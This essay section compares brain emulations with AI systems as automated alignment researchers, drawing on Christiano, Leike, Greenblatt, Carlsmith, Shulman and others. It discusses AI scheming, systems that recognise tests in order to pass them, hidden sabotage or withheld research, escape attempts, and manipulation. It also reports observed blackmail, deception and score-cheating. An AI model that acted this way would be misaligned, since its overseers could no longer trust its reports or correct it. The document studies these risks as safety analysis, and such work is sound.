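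In his replies, Christiano accepts that exact imitation is implausible and says that his plan doesn't depend on it. Much of the safety that copying was supposed to provide therefore has to come from oversight. He wants a smarter AI system to oversee a weaker one, with enough access to the weaker system's thinking to notice harmful side effects. He also wants ways to find the situations where a system is most likely to behave badly. He considers both problems hard, and says that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely conclude that his approach was doomed.

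Imitation also loses an emulated scientist's ability to spend a year on one problem. As Yudkowsky understood Christiano's scheme, its imitators would work for only a day, because researchers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky imagines agents who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and asks how a great many of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. They might do it by mechanically following instructions that none of them understood. But then their good intentions would give no protection, because no agent in the system could tell whether the method was being used for good or bad.

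Christiano replies that aligned parts do not automatically make an aligned whole. He aims to start with weak agents that are not pursuing anything harmful and combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful aims. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far intellectual work can be divided into small pieces, and suggests settling this with experiments on simple tasks.

A 2025 proposal made the connection with emulation explicit again by treating alignment as a gradual form of uploading. It describes a program that acts on its best guess about a person's interests while it continues to study her. If it learned enough, it would contain something equivalent to an emulation of her. To avoid needing a complete brain scan, developers would train an imitator on recordings of her brain activity as well as her behaviour. At first, the brain recordings would almost reveal her next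 action. Developers would then supply recordings from further and further before the action, so that the imitator had to learn how she makes decisions.

Brain data might restore some of what iterated amplification gave up, because it is evidence about how a person reaches a decision. The proposal still depends on the imitator behaving like the person in situations unlike those it was trained on, and nobody has a good theory of when that will happen. The proposal would also probably use computing power much less efficiently than ordinary AI training. Like AI-assisted emulation, it would therefore work best if developers of more powerful systems agreed to wait.

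### From Leike's proposal to Greenblatt's

Most current plans require an AI system that can do research about as well as a human expert and behaves well enough for developers to use the results. The system doesn't have to resemble any particular person.

Leike published the proposal in March 2022 in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. It requires only a system good enough to help align the next one, which can then help with the one after that, whereas Christiano's first scheme tried to specify a satisfactory final goal in advance. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* justifies working in stages on the grounds that nobody knows a method that will keep working however capable AI becomes, and that future systems will probably have problems that present ones don't. A team that tried to finish the whole job today would have to guess those problems.

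In its Superalignment programme of July 2023, OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core problem. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". The team's first research paper, published in December 2023, was about how a weak model might supervise a stronger one (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, 2023). Wen and colleagues gave the same problem to their AI agents in 2026.

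OpenAI ended the programme before its deadline. Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024, and it dissolved their team that month. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to new products and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic, another AI developer, to continue the same line of work. The programme ended too early to show much about whether an automated researcher can align a superintelligence, but its closure shows that a company can abandon a promise of this kind within a year.

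Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the main goal of people in his field should be to safely replace themselves with AI systems, which could then deal with superintelligence. On this view, the practical task for humans is to establish when an AI system is trustworthy enough to take over their work.

In 2026 Redwood Research published a more detailed account by Ryan Greenblatt of what handing the work to AI systems might involve. He uses *deferring* to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, make the strategic decisions, and deal with dangers from outside the project, such as misaligned AI built by rivals, terrorism and hostile governments. Unlike Leike's AI researcher, which only has to produce good research, these systems would also have to judge how much time the project has for it.

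Greenblatt mostly considers a project that is short on time. He thinks it should defer to AI systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research, carry out the results and make strategic decisions. He expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme, and they are generally easier for people to oversee on a given task and would have more difficulty seizing power. The research could still be fast, because AI systems no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than humans.

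The minimum may be hard to identify, partly because it is unclear whether the systems need to learn new subjects as efficiently as the best human experts. Greenblatt tentatively thinks they don't, because AI can make up for slower learning with more data. If they do, systems that learn that efficiently would probably be far better than humans in many fields, since they would also have more data. The project would then have passed the cautious level he recommends before it had a usable delegate. Waiting for a more capable system could also be right if it did better on tasks that people find hard to check, but developers would have to weigh this against a greater risk of scheming.

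The plan leaves humans with authority over long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI systems are supposed to remain *corrigible*, meaning they continue to accept correction from a chosen group of people or a human institution. Greenblatt says that rushing all this would carry huge risks, and he would much prefer more time. Most of his discussion assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, which he regards as a large part of the difficulty.

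Greenblatt still includes emulation as one possible end point. AI systems might hand the problem to emulated minds, or help arrange a pause of several decades in which humans did the research. He focuses on continued reliance on AI partly because he thinks those other outcomes would be harder to reach.

### Why Carlsmith aims for an alignment MVP

Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for humans to build a safe superintelligence on their own. He now thinks this was the wrong question, because humans lose nothing in principle by building an alignment MVP first. Developers already expect AI to help build superintelligence, so he sees no reason to imagine humans doing all the safety work.

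He also thinks that, in practice, building an MVP first is likely to be quicker and to have a better chance of success for any given amount of time, computing power and human labour, because he believes the MVP is much the easier of the two to build.

A simple calculation shows what this practical claim requires. Let *h* be the chance that humans working alone solve the problem before a deadline. Let *p* be the chance that they build a safe MVP early enough to use it, and *q* the chance that humans and the MVP together then finish in the time that remains. Building the MVP first is better only if

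p × q > h.

If *h* is 20% and *p* is 60%, the MVP path is better when *q* is above one third. If *p* is only 30%, *q* has to be above two thirds. These numbers are invented, but they show how a deadline changes the argument, because humans might spend so long building their assistant that neither they nor the assistant can finish in time.

The consequences of failure also vary. If a project can see that its MVP is not good enough, it can return to human research or ask for more time. But if it mistakes a scheming system for a safe one, it may base its next system on sabotaged results and end up worse off than if it had never tried. A project therefore needs to be able to recognise a real MVP, even if it is very likely to build something that looks like one.

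Carlsmith thinks that somebody will probably have AI capable of serving as an MVP before humans lose control. He reasons that an AI able to take control from humans should also be able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts, and would probably need to do so eventually to solve the alignment problem for itself. On this view, the main danger is that developers will have a capable enough system but fail to get the research out of it safely.

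This could happen without any scheming. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers might also fail to do the many unglamorous jobs needed to turn a capable model into a useful researcher. Even after building an MVP, they might not give it enough time, staff or computing power. Carlsmith considers these practical failures extremely serious. He thinks developers simply have to do the work and hold back AI development enough to have time for it.

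### If top human research is not enough

The whole approach could fail in principle in two ways. Humans might be unable to build an alignment MVP, even with help from weaker AI. Or they might build one, but no amount of research at its level would be enough, and it would also be unable to help build somewhat more capable researchers that could finish the task.

Carlsmith sees two possible responses. Humanity could decide never to build superintelligence, or it could try to enhance human researchers through emulation or biological means. He argues that anyone who prefers enhanced humans at this point has to explain why they would do better than an alignment MVP. The best explanation depends on what went wrong.

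If the obstacle is trust, emulation has a clear advantage, because an accurate copy of a decent person would keep that person's values. Emulated experts could then be useful even if they were no better at research than the AI systems developers were afraid to use.

Emulation has no such advantage if developers already have a trustworthy MVP and expert-level research has proved insufficient. A thousand fast copies of an excellent scientist would still produce expert-level research, which won't help if no amount of it could solve the problem. To help, enhanced humans would have to be cleverer than today's best experts, or better in some other relevant way, such as at judging philosophical arguments.

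Carlsmith expects enhancement to produce researchers better than existing humans, but Bostrom's doubts about modified emulations apply here. Developers could instead select exceptional people and leave their brains unchanged, though this would limit how much more intelligent the researchers could be. The case for emulation is therefore strongest when people cannot trust machine researchers, and weaker when the machine researchers are good but stuck.

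AI systems that fall short of an MVP could still help people learn which situation they are in. They might run experiments that reveal how often a promising method fails, or collect evidence that more capable systems will be too dangerous to build. Carlsmith thinks such evidence could help persuade people to respond, for example by slowing AI development. Automated research would then be useful even to someone who believes it will never produce a safe superintelligence.

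### Automation and hand-off

Humans can remain responsible for alignment research after it is automated. Carlsmith uses *hand-off* for the point after which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research sound and safe. An alignment MVP can come well before hand-off. AI systems might choose the experiments, run them and write up the results while people read the work and intervene when they notice a problem. This oversight need not slow the research, because people don't have to approve each step before the next one begins. In principle, people could continue to make the research safer even if the AI researchers were much better than any human.

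How close a company is to hand-off depends on how much difference human involvement makes. A company might require a senior scientist to sign every report, but if she cannot follow the reasoning and never rejects anything, her signature adds no safety. Such a company could reach hand-off gradually without deciding to. Another company might automate more of its research and still be further from hand-off because its staff could find serious mistakes and stop the work.

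Under full deference, as Greenblatt describes it, developers trust AI systems with everything, including strategy, and no longer have safeguards that would protect them if the systems turned out to be seeking power. At the other extreme, developers assume the worst about an AI system and rely entirely on controlling it. Partial deference lies in between. For example, people might keep strategic decisions for themselves until a later generation of AI was good enough to make them.

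OpenAI's 2023 target was an automated researcher, which it could have built with humans still supervising, and hand-off would have been a further decision. Carlsmith notes that developers will have to weigh the extra safety people provide against any loss of competitiveness. Greenblatt expects human intellectual work to become uncompetitive quickly, and thinks developers should move to full deference once their systems are trustworthy and competent enough to keep improving in both respects. If he is right about the speed, people may be able to meaningfully supervise expert-level AI researchers for only a short time.

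## Whether the researcher can be trusted

Once humans can no longer supervise the research closely, a project has to rely on the researcher's own aims. It would trust an emulation because the emulation inherits its aims from a known person, and an AI system because it has been trained and then tested.

The evidence that an emulation can be trusted comes from the original person's life. It can mislead if the copy is inaccurate or later changes, or if its new position brings out a side of the person that nobody had seen. For an AI system, the evidence comes from its behaviour in training and tests, and it misleads if the system behaves well there for reasons that won't apply later. In practice the two kinds of evidence overlap, because a careful project would also test its emulations, and AI systems that learn from human writing inherit something from people.

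### What an emulation would inherit

The simplest argument for inheritance is that most people would not turn against themselves. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the 2025 proposal for gradual uploading, treats this as proof that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. An emulation that runs faster than the original person is more capable but still cares about the same things. The author imagines being emulated and expects both versions to want to protect the same family and friends and work on the same mathematical problems.

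The author is confident of a weak claim, that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, so if it became all-powerful it would protect her and try to improve her life. A stronger claim is that an emulation could be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even acting only on the wishes she had before the scan. The author thinks this is roughly true of some people but not others, since nothing forces a person to cooperate with her copy. An emulation that had to work constantly for no reward might scheme to take back the life it remembers.

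Even the strong claim is about one person and her own copy, but a delegate has to work for everybody else as well. *3. Uploading*, part of an online series on AI and ethics, objects that having human values is different from being aligned with other humans. Stalin, for example, had human desires but was not aligned with the people he ruled. The author adds that people would never have needed locks or police if they were aligned with one another. A fully aligned agent would have no selfish interests and would want to survive only to keep helping, and even very good parents are not that selfless.

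No emulation would meet this standard, but the job may not require it. Hospitals let doctors run drug trials without checking that they are morally perfect, relying instead on ordinary scruples and on institutions that catch a good deal of serious misconduct. Those institutions might fail with emulations. The author argues that the law can restrain people because they have ordinary human abilities, and even then many crimes go unsolved. An emulation that could copy and improve itself would be much harder to hold to account, and even a very moral person with those abilities might become a meddling autocrat. The author concludes that enhanced uploads would need an aligned AI system, smarter than any of them, to police them. If so, the emulation plan has the order backwards, because people would have to solve AI alignment before they could safely upload anyone.

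This conclusion mainly concerns uploads that enhance themselves and compete for power. A project that ran a few unmodified emulations on its own hardware would face a smaller version of the problem. Salamon proposed preparing for it with mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that give self-interested people a reason to behave as the designer wants.

A candidate's past would still show only how she behaves with an ordinary person's powers, not how she would behave when leading a thousand copies of herself, which nobody has ever done. Salamon's repeated trials could partly make up for this by staging the temptations she would face in that position. Emulating several different people might also be safer than making many copies of one, since copies would share the same weaknesses and could more easily act together.

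### How a copy can stop being the person

All this assumes that the copy is accurate, but a project may produce a useful emulation before an accurate one. In 2012, Shulman suggested that early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whose makers had gradually altered them to work better. If an emulated physicist could no longer do mathematics, her employers would notice immediately, but they could take much longer to notice that she no longer minded hurting people.

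Deliberate editing would make this worse. In their 2011 talk, Salamon and Shulman mentioned that emulations could enhance their own brains, but warned that with editing "the brains can become inhuman fast". The temptation to edit would be strong because experiments would be so easy to run. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines an employer experimenting on thousands or millions of copies of one worker, changing their software to imitate the effects of drugs and surgery. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The employer would delete those copies and use the best performers as the starting point for the next round.

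Selection of this kind improves whatever the employer measures, and output is easier to measure than kindness. Shulman argues that if employers can copy workers freely, wages will fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware, and a slightly more productive line of emulations can then undercut the others. An alteration that increases output could spread even if it also increases the risk of insanity or a change of values, because those who refuse it may go out of business. After enough rounds of this, earlier generations might see nothing of value in the emulations that remained. A well-funded research project would face less of this pressure than a company selling labour, but it would face some if rivals were close behind.

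An accurate, unedited emulation could also change just by living for a long time. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* warns that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than its surroundings might go insane. A slower one would still drift from its original, and would have to keep studying her to know what she now wanted. The author suspects that near-perfect alignment would usually decay into the weak kind, or perhaps something worse. An emulation that worked through Salamon's 4,000 years of thought would have to keep its original's values for about fifty human lifetimes.

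Shulman's 2010 paper describes a possible remedy. Researchers test copies of a saved emulation, as in Salamon's repeated trials, and inspect the software directly until they have a clear picture of its loyalties. They then use fresh copies for the work and delete each one after a limited time, before experience can change its values. Shulman's superorganisms are groups of related emulations that accept such terms for a shared aim. Some people might accept deletion because they regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might fear it but be willing to die for a cause, as soldiers sometimes are.

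The method could produce a police force of identical officers, one for each of the other residents. Shulman points out that such a force could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

The method suits short tasks better than research. A scientist who is reset every evening cannot spend a year on a problem. Shulman allows for longer jobs by letting an emulation learn what the job requires, then saving and copying the new version. But the new version has had new experiences, so the project has to test her again. Separating learning from value change would be particularly hard in alignment research, because someone who thinks for years about what an AI system should value may well change her own values. Erasing every such change would lose some of the insight the project wanted, but keeping them all could leave it relying on somebody it would not have chosen.

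### Using untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones

In a 2012 paper, Shulman considered what to do if crude emulations come first. A business or state that waited for better ones would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that somebody will widely deploy untrustworthy emulations. Shulman therefore asked whether people could use intelligent but untrusted emulations to develop trustworthy ones much sooner.

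Shulman thought that accurate, trustworthy emulations could do anything a human development team can do, and that a hundredfold improvement in hardware would let them do it about a hundred times faster, apart from delays while other programs ran. Untrusted emulations might try to escape or sabotage the project, so humans would have to supervise them. Supervision would reduce the gain in speed, because it would restrict what the emulations could do and leave them waiting for slower human colleagues. He discussed tools for this supervision and argued that research could still go much faster than it would without the emulations.

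This is a more modest job than making superintelligence safe, because the untrusted emulations only have to help produce a better copy of a person, and their supervisors can compare the copy with the original. The comparison would be least reliable for character, because supervisors might not notice a slight change in a successor's loyalties for years, while they would notice an improved memory in an afternoon.

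People who use AI for alignment research today are in much the same position. Their systems became useful before anyone could show that they were trustworthy, rivals are unlikely to wait, and one of the best uses for them is finding better grounds for trust. Shulman's project did have the advantage of a clear end point, because an accurate copy of a well-chosen person would be about as trustworthy as that person. AI developers have no original to copy, so they also have to work out what a trustworthy system would be like.

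### The moral cost of testing a person

If an emulation is accurate, the resetting, copying and deleting may be happening to somebody conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that in 2080 builds an emulation, Emma, from the combined brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma isn't a copy of any one person, so OpenMind can't count on inherited values and has to train and test her, much as developers do with AI systems now.

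OpenMind deceives Emma to test her. It makes her believe that she has escaped into the real world, gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erases her memory and adjusts her brain when she chooses badly. It causes her stress and fear when she has unaligned thoughts, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. For office work, it often returns her to a state in which she thinks she has just had a nap and a nice holiday. One stage of the testing lasts about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

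Bradley and Saad identify ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They argue that any of these wrongs could easily occur, and that developers would have to avoid or justify every one. They don't claim that her case is typical or that ethical alignment is impossible.

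They find the obvious defences weak. Later pleasures wouldn't cancel the wrongs, and would do nothing for copies the company had already deleted. The company can't easily plead self-defence against a danger it created. It also can't rely on Emma's consent, because consent has to be informed and many of the tests work only if she doesn't know about them. The company would also have shaped her mind before she could agree.

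The case for consent would be stronger with an emulation of a single volunteer, who could agree before the scan to be deceived, as people in psychology experiments sometimes do. But the emulation, not the volunteer, would undergo the tests, and she might regret an agreement she remembered making.

The problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. On current evidence, they think the chance that her interests matter about as much as a human's should be put at 1% or more. Even at 1%, they argue, the expected harm is enormous because of the number of copies and the length of the process.

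Bradley and Saad then extend the argument to more capable AI systems that could arrive soon. Their example is Antony, a system from 2030 that matches or exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, monitors its own internal state and keeps learning from experience. They argue that Antony would deserve moral consideration because it could plausibly have moral interests. If such systems do have moral interests, aligning them would plausibly involve destroying, deceiving, brainwashing, confining and stunting them. An alignment MVP could easily be a system like Antony. Choosing AI over emulation would therefore make moral harm less certain, but might not prevent it. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating systems that merit moral consideration until they have dealt with these problems.

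This also matters for safety. An emulation that found out what its testers had done would have a grievance against them, and the case for inheritance is weakest for such an emulation.

### What tests can show about an AI system's aims

OpenMind hides its tests from Emma because she could otherwise behave well during them and badly afterwards. AI developers have the same difficulty, because good behaviour in a test is evidence of good aims only if a system with bad aims would probably have behaved differently.

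Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system is scheming, and that an honest system would pass a series of tests 95% of the time. If a schemer would pass only 5% of the time, then after a pass the probability of scheming falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%.

If the schemer recognises the tests and also passes 95% of the time, the probability stays at 20%, and more tests of the same kind won't change it. These numbers are invented, but they show why developers need to know whether a system can tell when they are testing it.

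Tests can also mislead when the system isn't scheming. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt notes that a system might behave differently just because a situation obviously looks like a test. Someone could have tampered with its training data, or could discover after the tests that a certain input turns it against its developers. Other faults might appear only when many copies work together, or after they have worked for a long time. Emulations could have some of these problems too, but an AI system has no earlier life to help developers recognise a misleading result.

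Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's work. An employer worried about mistakes, or about an employee trying to get a good performance review, can use ordinary checks. An employer who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail needs much stricter ones, because the employee may design the damage to stay hidden long after the review. Scientists have rarely had to guard against colleagues like that. Withheld work could be even harder to detect, since people may not notice that an idea is missing if nobody else has had it.

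Carlsmith considers three routes to safe research despite the possibility of scheming. In the most comfortable one, scheming does not arise by default. He wrote in 2025 that current models were quite unlikely to be scheming. If AI systems that could replace most expert researchers arrived soon, developers would probably build them in similar ways, so perhaps those systems wouldn't scheme either. The work also may not require all the traits a schemer needs, which are understanding its own situation, making and carrying out plans, and caring about results far in the future. Alignment research has a distant goal, but a system that runs one experiment doesn't have to share it.

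Some people Carlsmith has encountered expect any AI capable of serious science to be a schemer by default. On one version of this view, the AI would reflect on what it really wanted, find that this differed from what humans want, and try to take power. Carlsmith observes that the view implies strong limits on the science people can do with AIs that aren't schemers. Further experience should therefore show whether the view is right.

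Developers can more reasonably hope that scheming won't arise if they use AI for narrow research than if they defer to it fully. Greenblatt's delegate could hardly make strategic decisions without understanding its situation and planning well ahead, so developers would be giving it much of what a schemer needs.

If scheming does arise, developers might detect and prevent it. They can observe a system in a huge range of situations, examine its internal workings and written reasoning, and practise on small models that they have deliberately made misaligned. Carlsmith expects AI systems to be useful in this work even before they can automate all alignment research. Researchers could also study how a system's behaviour changes between easy tasks and harder ones that people can still judge, and use the pattern to predict how it will behave on tasks people can't judge. The pattern could be very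 informative if the system is honest, but a schemer could distort it, so developers can rely on it only after making progress against scheming by other means.

The remaining option is to get useful research from AI systems even though they are scheming. Carlsmith considers this so dangerous that developers should first look for a different plan.

### Judgement on open questions

Greenblatt thinks ruling out scheming would not be enough, because his delegate also has to decide which risks to work on first, when to slow down, and whether an untestable argument about a future system is sound. An honest system could make these decisions badly because it lacked the necessary judgement, or because it didn't fully apply its judgement when nobody could check the result.

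Greenblatt suggests aiming for systems that roughly match top human experts in AI safety in knowledge and judgement. These experts strongly disagree, so matching them might not be enough. He guesses that it would be, because experiments could resolve many of the disagreements and abundant AI labour would let a project follow several strategies at once.

The systems would also have to keep their aims through the equivalent of decades of human work, while they learned more about themselves and ideas spread among them. This resembles the problem of value change in emulations. But Greenblatt thinks it will be harder to get AI systems that can safely match top experts for something like a month than to extend that to a decade. With an accurate emulation of an expert, the first month should be relatively easy, and most of the uncertainty is about extending that to a decade.

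Better tests would help less with judgement than with scheming. Greenblatt thinks that if researchers had test situations that almost perfectly matched the real one, scheming would probably not be too hard to solve, but producing a system good enough to take over their research might still be difficult. He expects companies to do some of the work needed to build such a system anyway, because customers also want AI that performs well on tasks they cannot easily check.

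In a later essay on one part of the problem, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues that advanced AI systems will need to do *human-like philosophy*. Philosophers often take a familiar concept, such as knowledge or wrongdoing, propose a general account of it and test that account on unusual cases. When the account conflicts with their intuitions, they revise one or the other until the two fit together as well as possible. An AI system faces a similar task whenever it has to apply a concept from its training to a situation the training didn't cover.

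Carlsmith writes "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions may have no answer that every rational being would reach. One of his examples is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People could start with the same moral practices and extend them to this case in different ways, and there may be no fact that makes one way right. Humans might still care very much that AI systems extend moral concepts roughly as humans would. Teaching ethics to an AI system might then be more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics.

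He doesn't think an AI system needs a perfect understanding of every human concept. It doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that people don't want AI to kill everyone or lie about its motives. A system with a slightly alien idea of honesty might still be honest whenever it mattered. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster, and a well-behaved system could often ask when it was unsure.

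Manipulation is an important exception. A superintelligent system could influence people in ways they did not understand, and it would have to judge which of those ways were manipulative. It couldn't just ask them, because they wouldn't understand the case and its explanation might itself influence their answer. The system would need both the ability to extend the concept of manipulation as humans would want and the disposition to do so. Carlsmith expects the ability to come eventually with greater intelligence, though perhaps later than alignment researchers would like. He is more worried about the disposition, because a system could know what thoughtful humans would say and still act on some other idea. The disposition is difficult to train because no later event reveals whether a moral judgement was right, whereas people can compare an old forecast with what happened.

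An accurate emulation would do human-like philosophy by default, because it would form judgements through the same mental processes as the original person. This is probably the clearest advantage of inheritance, because it applies even where people don't know how to write a test. But the emulation would do one person's philosophy, and Carlsmith accepts that different humans might extend their values differently even after careful reflection. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* rejects the idea of general human values and aims only to align a system with a particular person. Whoever chose the person to emulate would therefore settle some moral questions in advance.

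Carlsmith suggests combining the two approaches. Developers would first build AI systems that don't go rogue and use them for work that doesn't require especially human-like judgement, which he thinks includes much of the research on whether new AI systems are safe. For more sensitive questions, people could use those systems to develop more human-like AI, to help create emulations, or to find ways for humans to keep making the decisions. Developers would have to address the risk of manipulation before then, because most of the advanced AI systems helping with this work, including work on emulation, would already be in a position to manipulate the people they were helping.

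### Why some researchers have become more optimistic

By early 2026, some researchers had concluded that AI systems would be easier to align than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former Redwood Research employee, left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

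One reason for the change is that today's language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing. Garriga-Alonso says this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that they inherit many humanlike motivations from that writing. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, because the most prominent systems learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself.

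A model trained on human writing inherits human traits much more loosely than an emulation would. The writing comes from many people, some of them cruel or dishonest, and the model can learn from all of them. Later training then affects which tendencies it shows. Carlsmith also expects models to learn to understand human values fairly easily, but a model that understands those values may not be disposed to act on them.

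Another reason for optimism is that new models have arrived in fairly small steps, so researchers have been able to find faults in one and try to correct them in the next. Garriga-Alonso argues that progress is too smooth, and new models too expensive, for any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But this isn't reassuring about hidden sabotage, because developers can only correct failures they notice.

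Other evidence is less encouraging. Researchers trying to provoke misaligned behaviour have observed blackmail, deception and cheating. Christiano warned in 2026 that models trained by ordinary methods increasingly cheat for high scores. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans. Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models far exceed human ability.

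These warnings are mostly about superintelligence, and a delegate would ideally be only about as capable as a human expert. Methods that would fail on a superintelligence could still be good enough for the delegate, which is a large part of the case for building it first. But Amodei thinks problems are particularly likely as AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding their actions. The delegate would be close to that level, and thousands of copies of a human-level researcher, each thinking thirty times faster than a person, might already be past it as a group.

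None of these researchers thinks the risk is negligible. Dalrymple's lowest figure is 5%, and Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He estimates that they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

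## Whether the researcher is fast enough

A delegate that people can trust still has to finish its work before somebody builds an unsafe superintelligence. Both plans are meant to save time by running their researchers on computers, but these researchers may think quickly and still take a long time to finish.

Suppose a safety question needs a year of one scientist's thought, followed by an experiment that takes a computer a month to run. An emulation thinking 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in under nine hours, then wait a month for the result. A thousand emulations running at normal speed could examine a thousand possible answers at once, but if each step of the reasoning depended on the one before, they would still need a year to complete it. The finishing date is what matters in a race, and neither thinking speed nor the number of copies determines it alone.

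### Salamon and Shulman's four-year lead

*Lead time* is how far a careful project is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it can spend on safety. Salamon and Shulman took their example from the nuclear bomb, where the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leader in a race for AI had emulations that ran 1,000 times faster than people, the same lead would give it

4 × 1,000 = 4,000 years

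of thought in which to design careful safety measures. At a speed-up of 100, which they also mentioned, it would have 400 years.

They made this conditional on having enough hardware to run the emulations that fast. This condition seems hard to meet, since the 2026 memo estimated that one emulation would need 20,000 high-end chips. The rival also has to keep working at human speed for all four years. If it stole the emulations after six months, the leader would have had 500 years of thought to itself, and from then on both sides would think equally fast.

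The bomb is also an example of what fast thinking can't do. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have had a bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. The United States also had to build factories to produce enriched uranium and plutonium.

### What Amdahl's law does to the lead

Computer engineers calculate the effect of such delays with Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job speeds up by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then for the whole job

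speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The part below the line is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. Suppose that 90% of safety research speeds up a thousandfold. The total speed-up is

1 / (0.1 + 0.0009) ≈ 9.9,

so a four-year lead is worth about 40 years of ordinary research. Even infinitely fast thinkers could raise the speed-up only to 10. For a delegate that thinks 30 times faster than a human, the speed-up is about 7.7, and a one-month lead is worth a little under eight months.

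Nobody has measured *p* for alignment research, and 90% is only an illustration. The result depends heavily on it.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Total speed-up if thinking is 30 times faster | Total speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Value of a four-year lead at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 8 years |
| 90% | 7.7 | 9.9 | 40 years |
| 99% | 23 | 91 | 364 years |
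| 100% | 30 | 1,000 | 4,000 years |

Experiments keep the share below 100%, because a training run takes as long as the computers need. Computing power is also scarce, and the researchers themselves use some of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human review has also become a bottleneck, because the company's AI systems now produce so much code.

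How much a faster mind speeds up research must depend on the kind of research. A philosophical argument about what it means for a machine to be honest may need no experiments, so a fast mind could finish it almost at once, though people would still have to judge it. A study of how models change over months of training would speed up much less.

Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic, because it assumes a fixed mix of thinking and experiments. An emulation that had to wait a month for a result would have more than 80 subjective years to plan the next experiment, and might then need fewer of them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model of AI development in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other. In this model, research output grows with the square root of labour. If the same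 were true of safety research, thinking 1,000 times faster would speed it up about 32 times, and the four-year lead would be equivalent to about 126 years of research at human speed. It is not yet clear how well thought can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues mention an attempt to estimate this for AI research, but its findings were inconclusive.

### Greenblatt's one-month lead

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses Amdahl's law to argue against waiting for a more capable delegate just because it would work faster. The expert-level systems he recommends might already run more than 30 times faster than people. A more capable system might work 500 times faster instead of 20. But humans would first need at least a few months to work out how to rely on either one safely, and those months would be the bottleneck.

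Suppose the preparations take three months and the remaining research would take humans one year. A delegate working 20 times faster finishes that research in 18 days, and one working 500 times faster finishes it in under a day, so the whole project takes about 109 days with the slower delegate and 92 with the faster one. But if the remaining research would take humans 20 years, the slower delegate needs a year to finish it and the faster one about two weeks. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on how much work remains after the hand-off.

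His partial answer is that the first delegate could decide whether to build a more capable one, and could spend a long time by its own standards studying the question. He also accepts that starting with a smarter system could be best if the first systems would otherwise have to improve themselves slowly and inefficiently, but he thinks that situation is unlikely.

Greenblatt estimates that, after a good start, the AI systems would have a "pretty high" chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He puts the chance at over 90%, but adds a question mark. The month begins when humans hand over the work, so it doesn't include their preparations.

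The estimate also assumes that those preparations have succeeded, meaning that the systems are not scheming, their test results are not badly misleading for some other reason, and their alignment and judgement are good enough for work that nobody can check.

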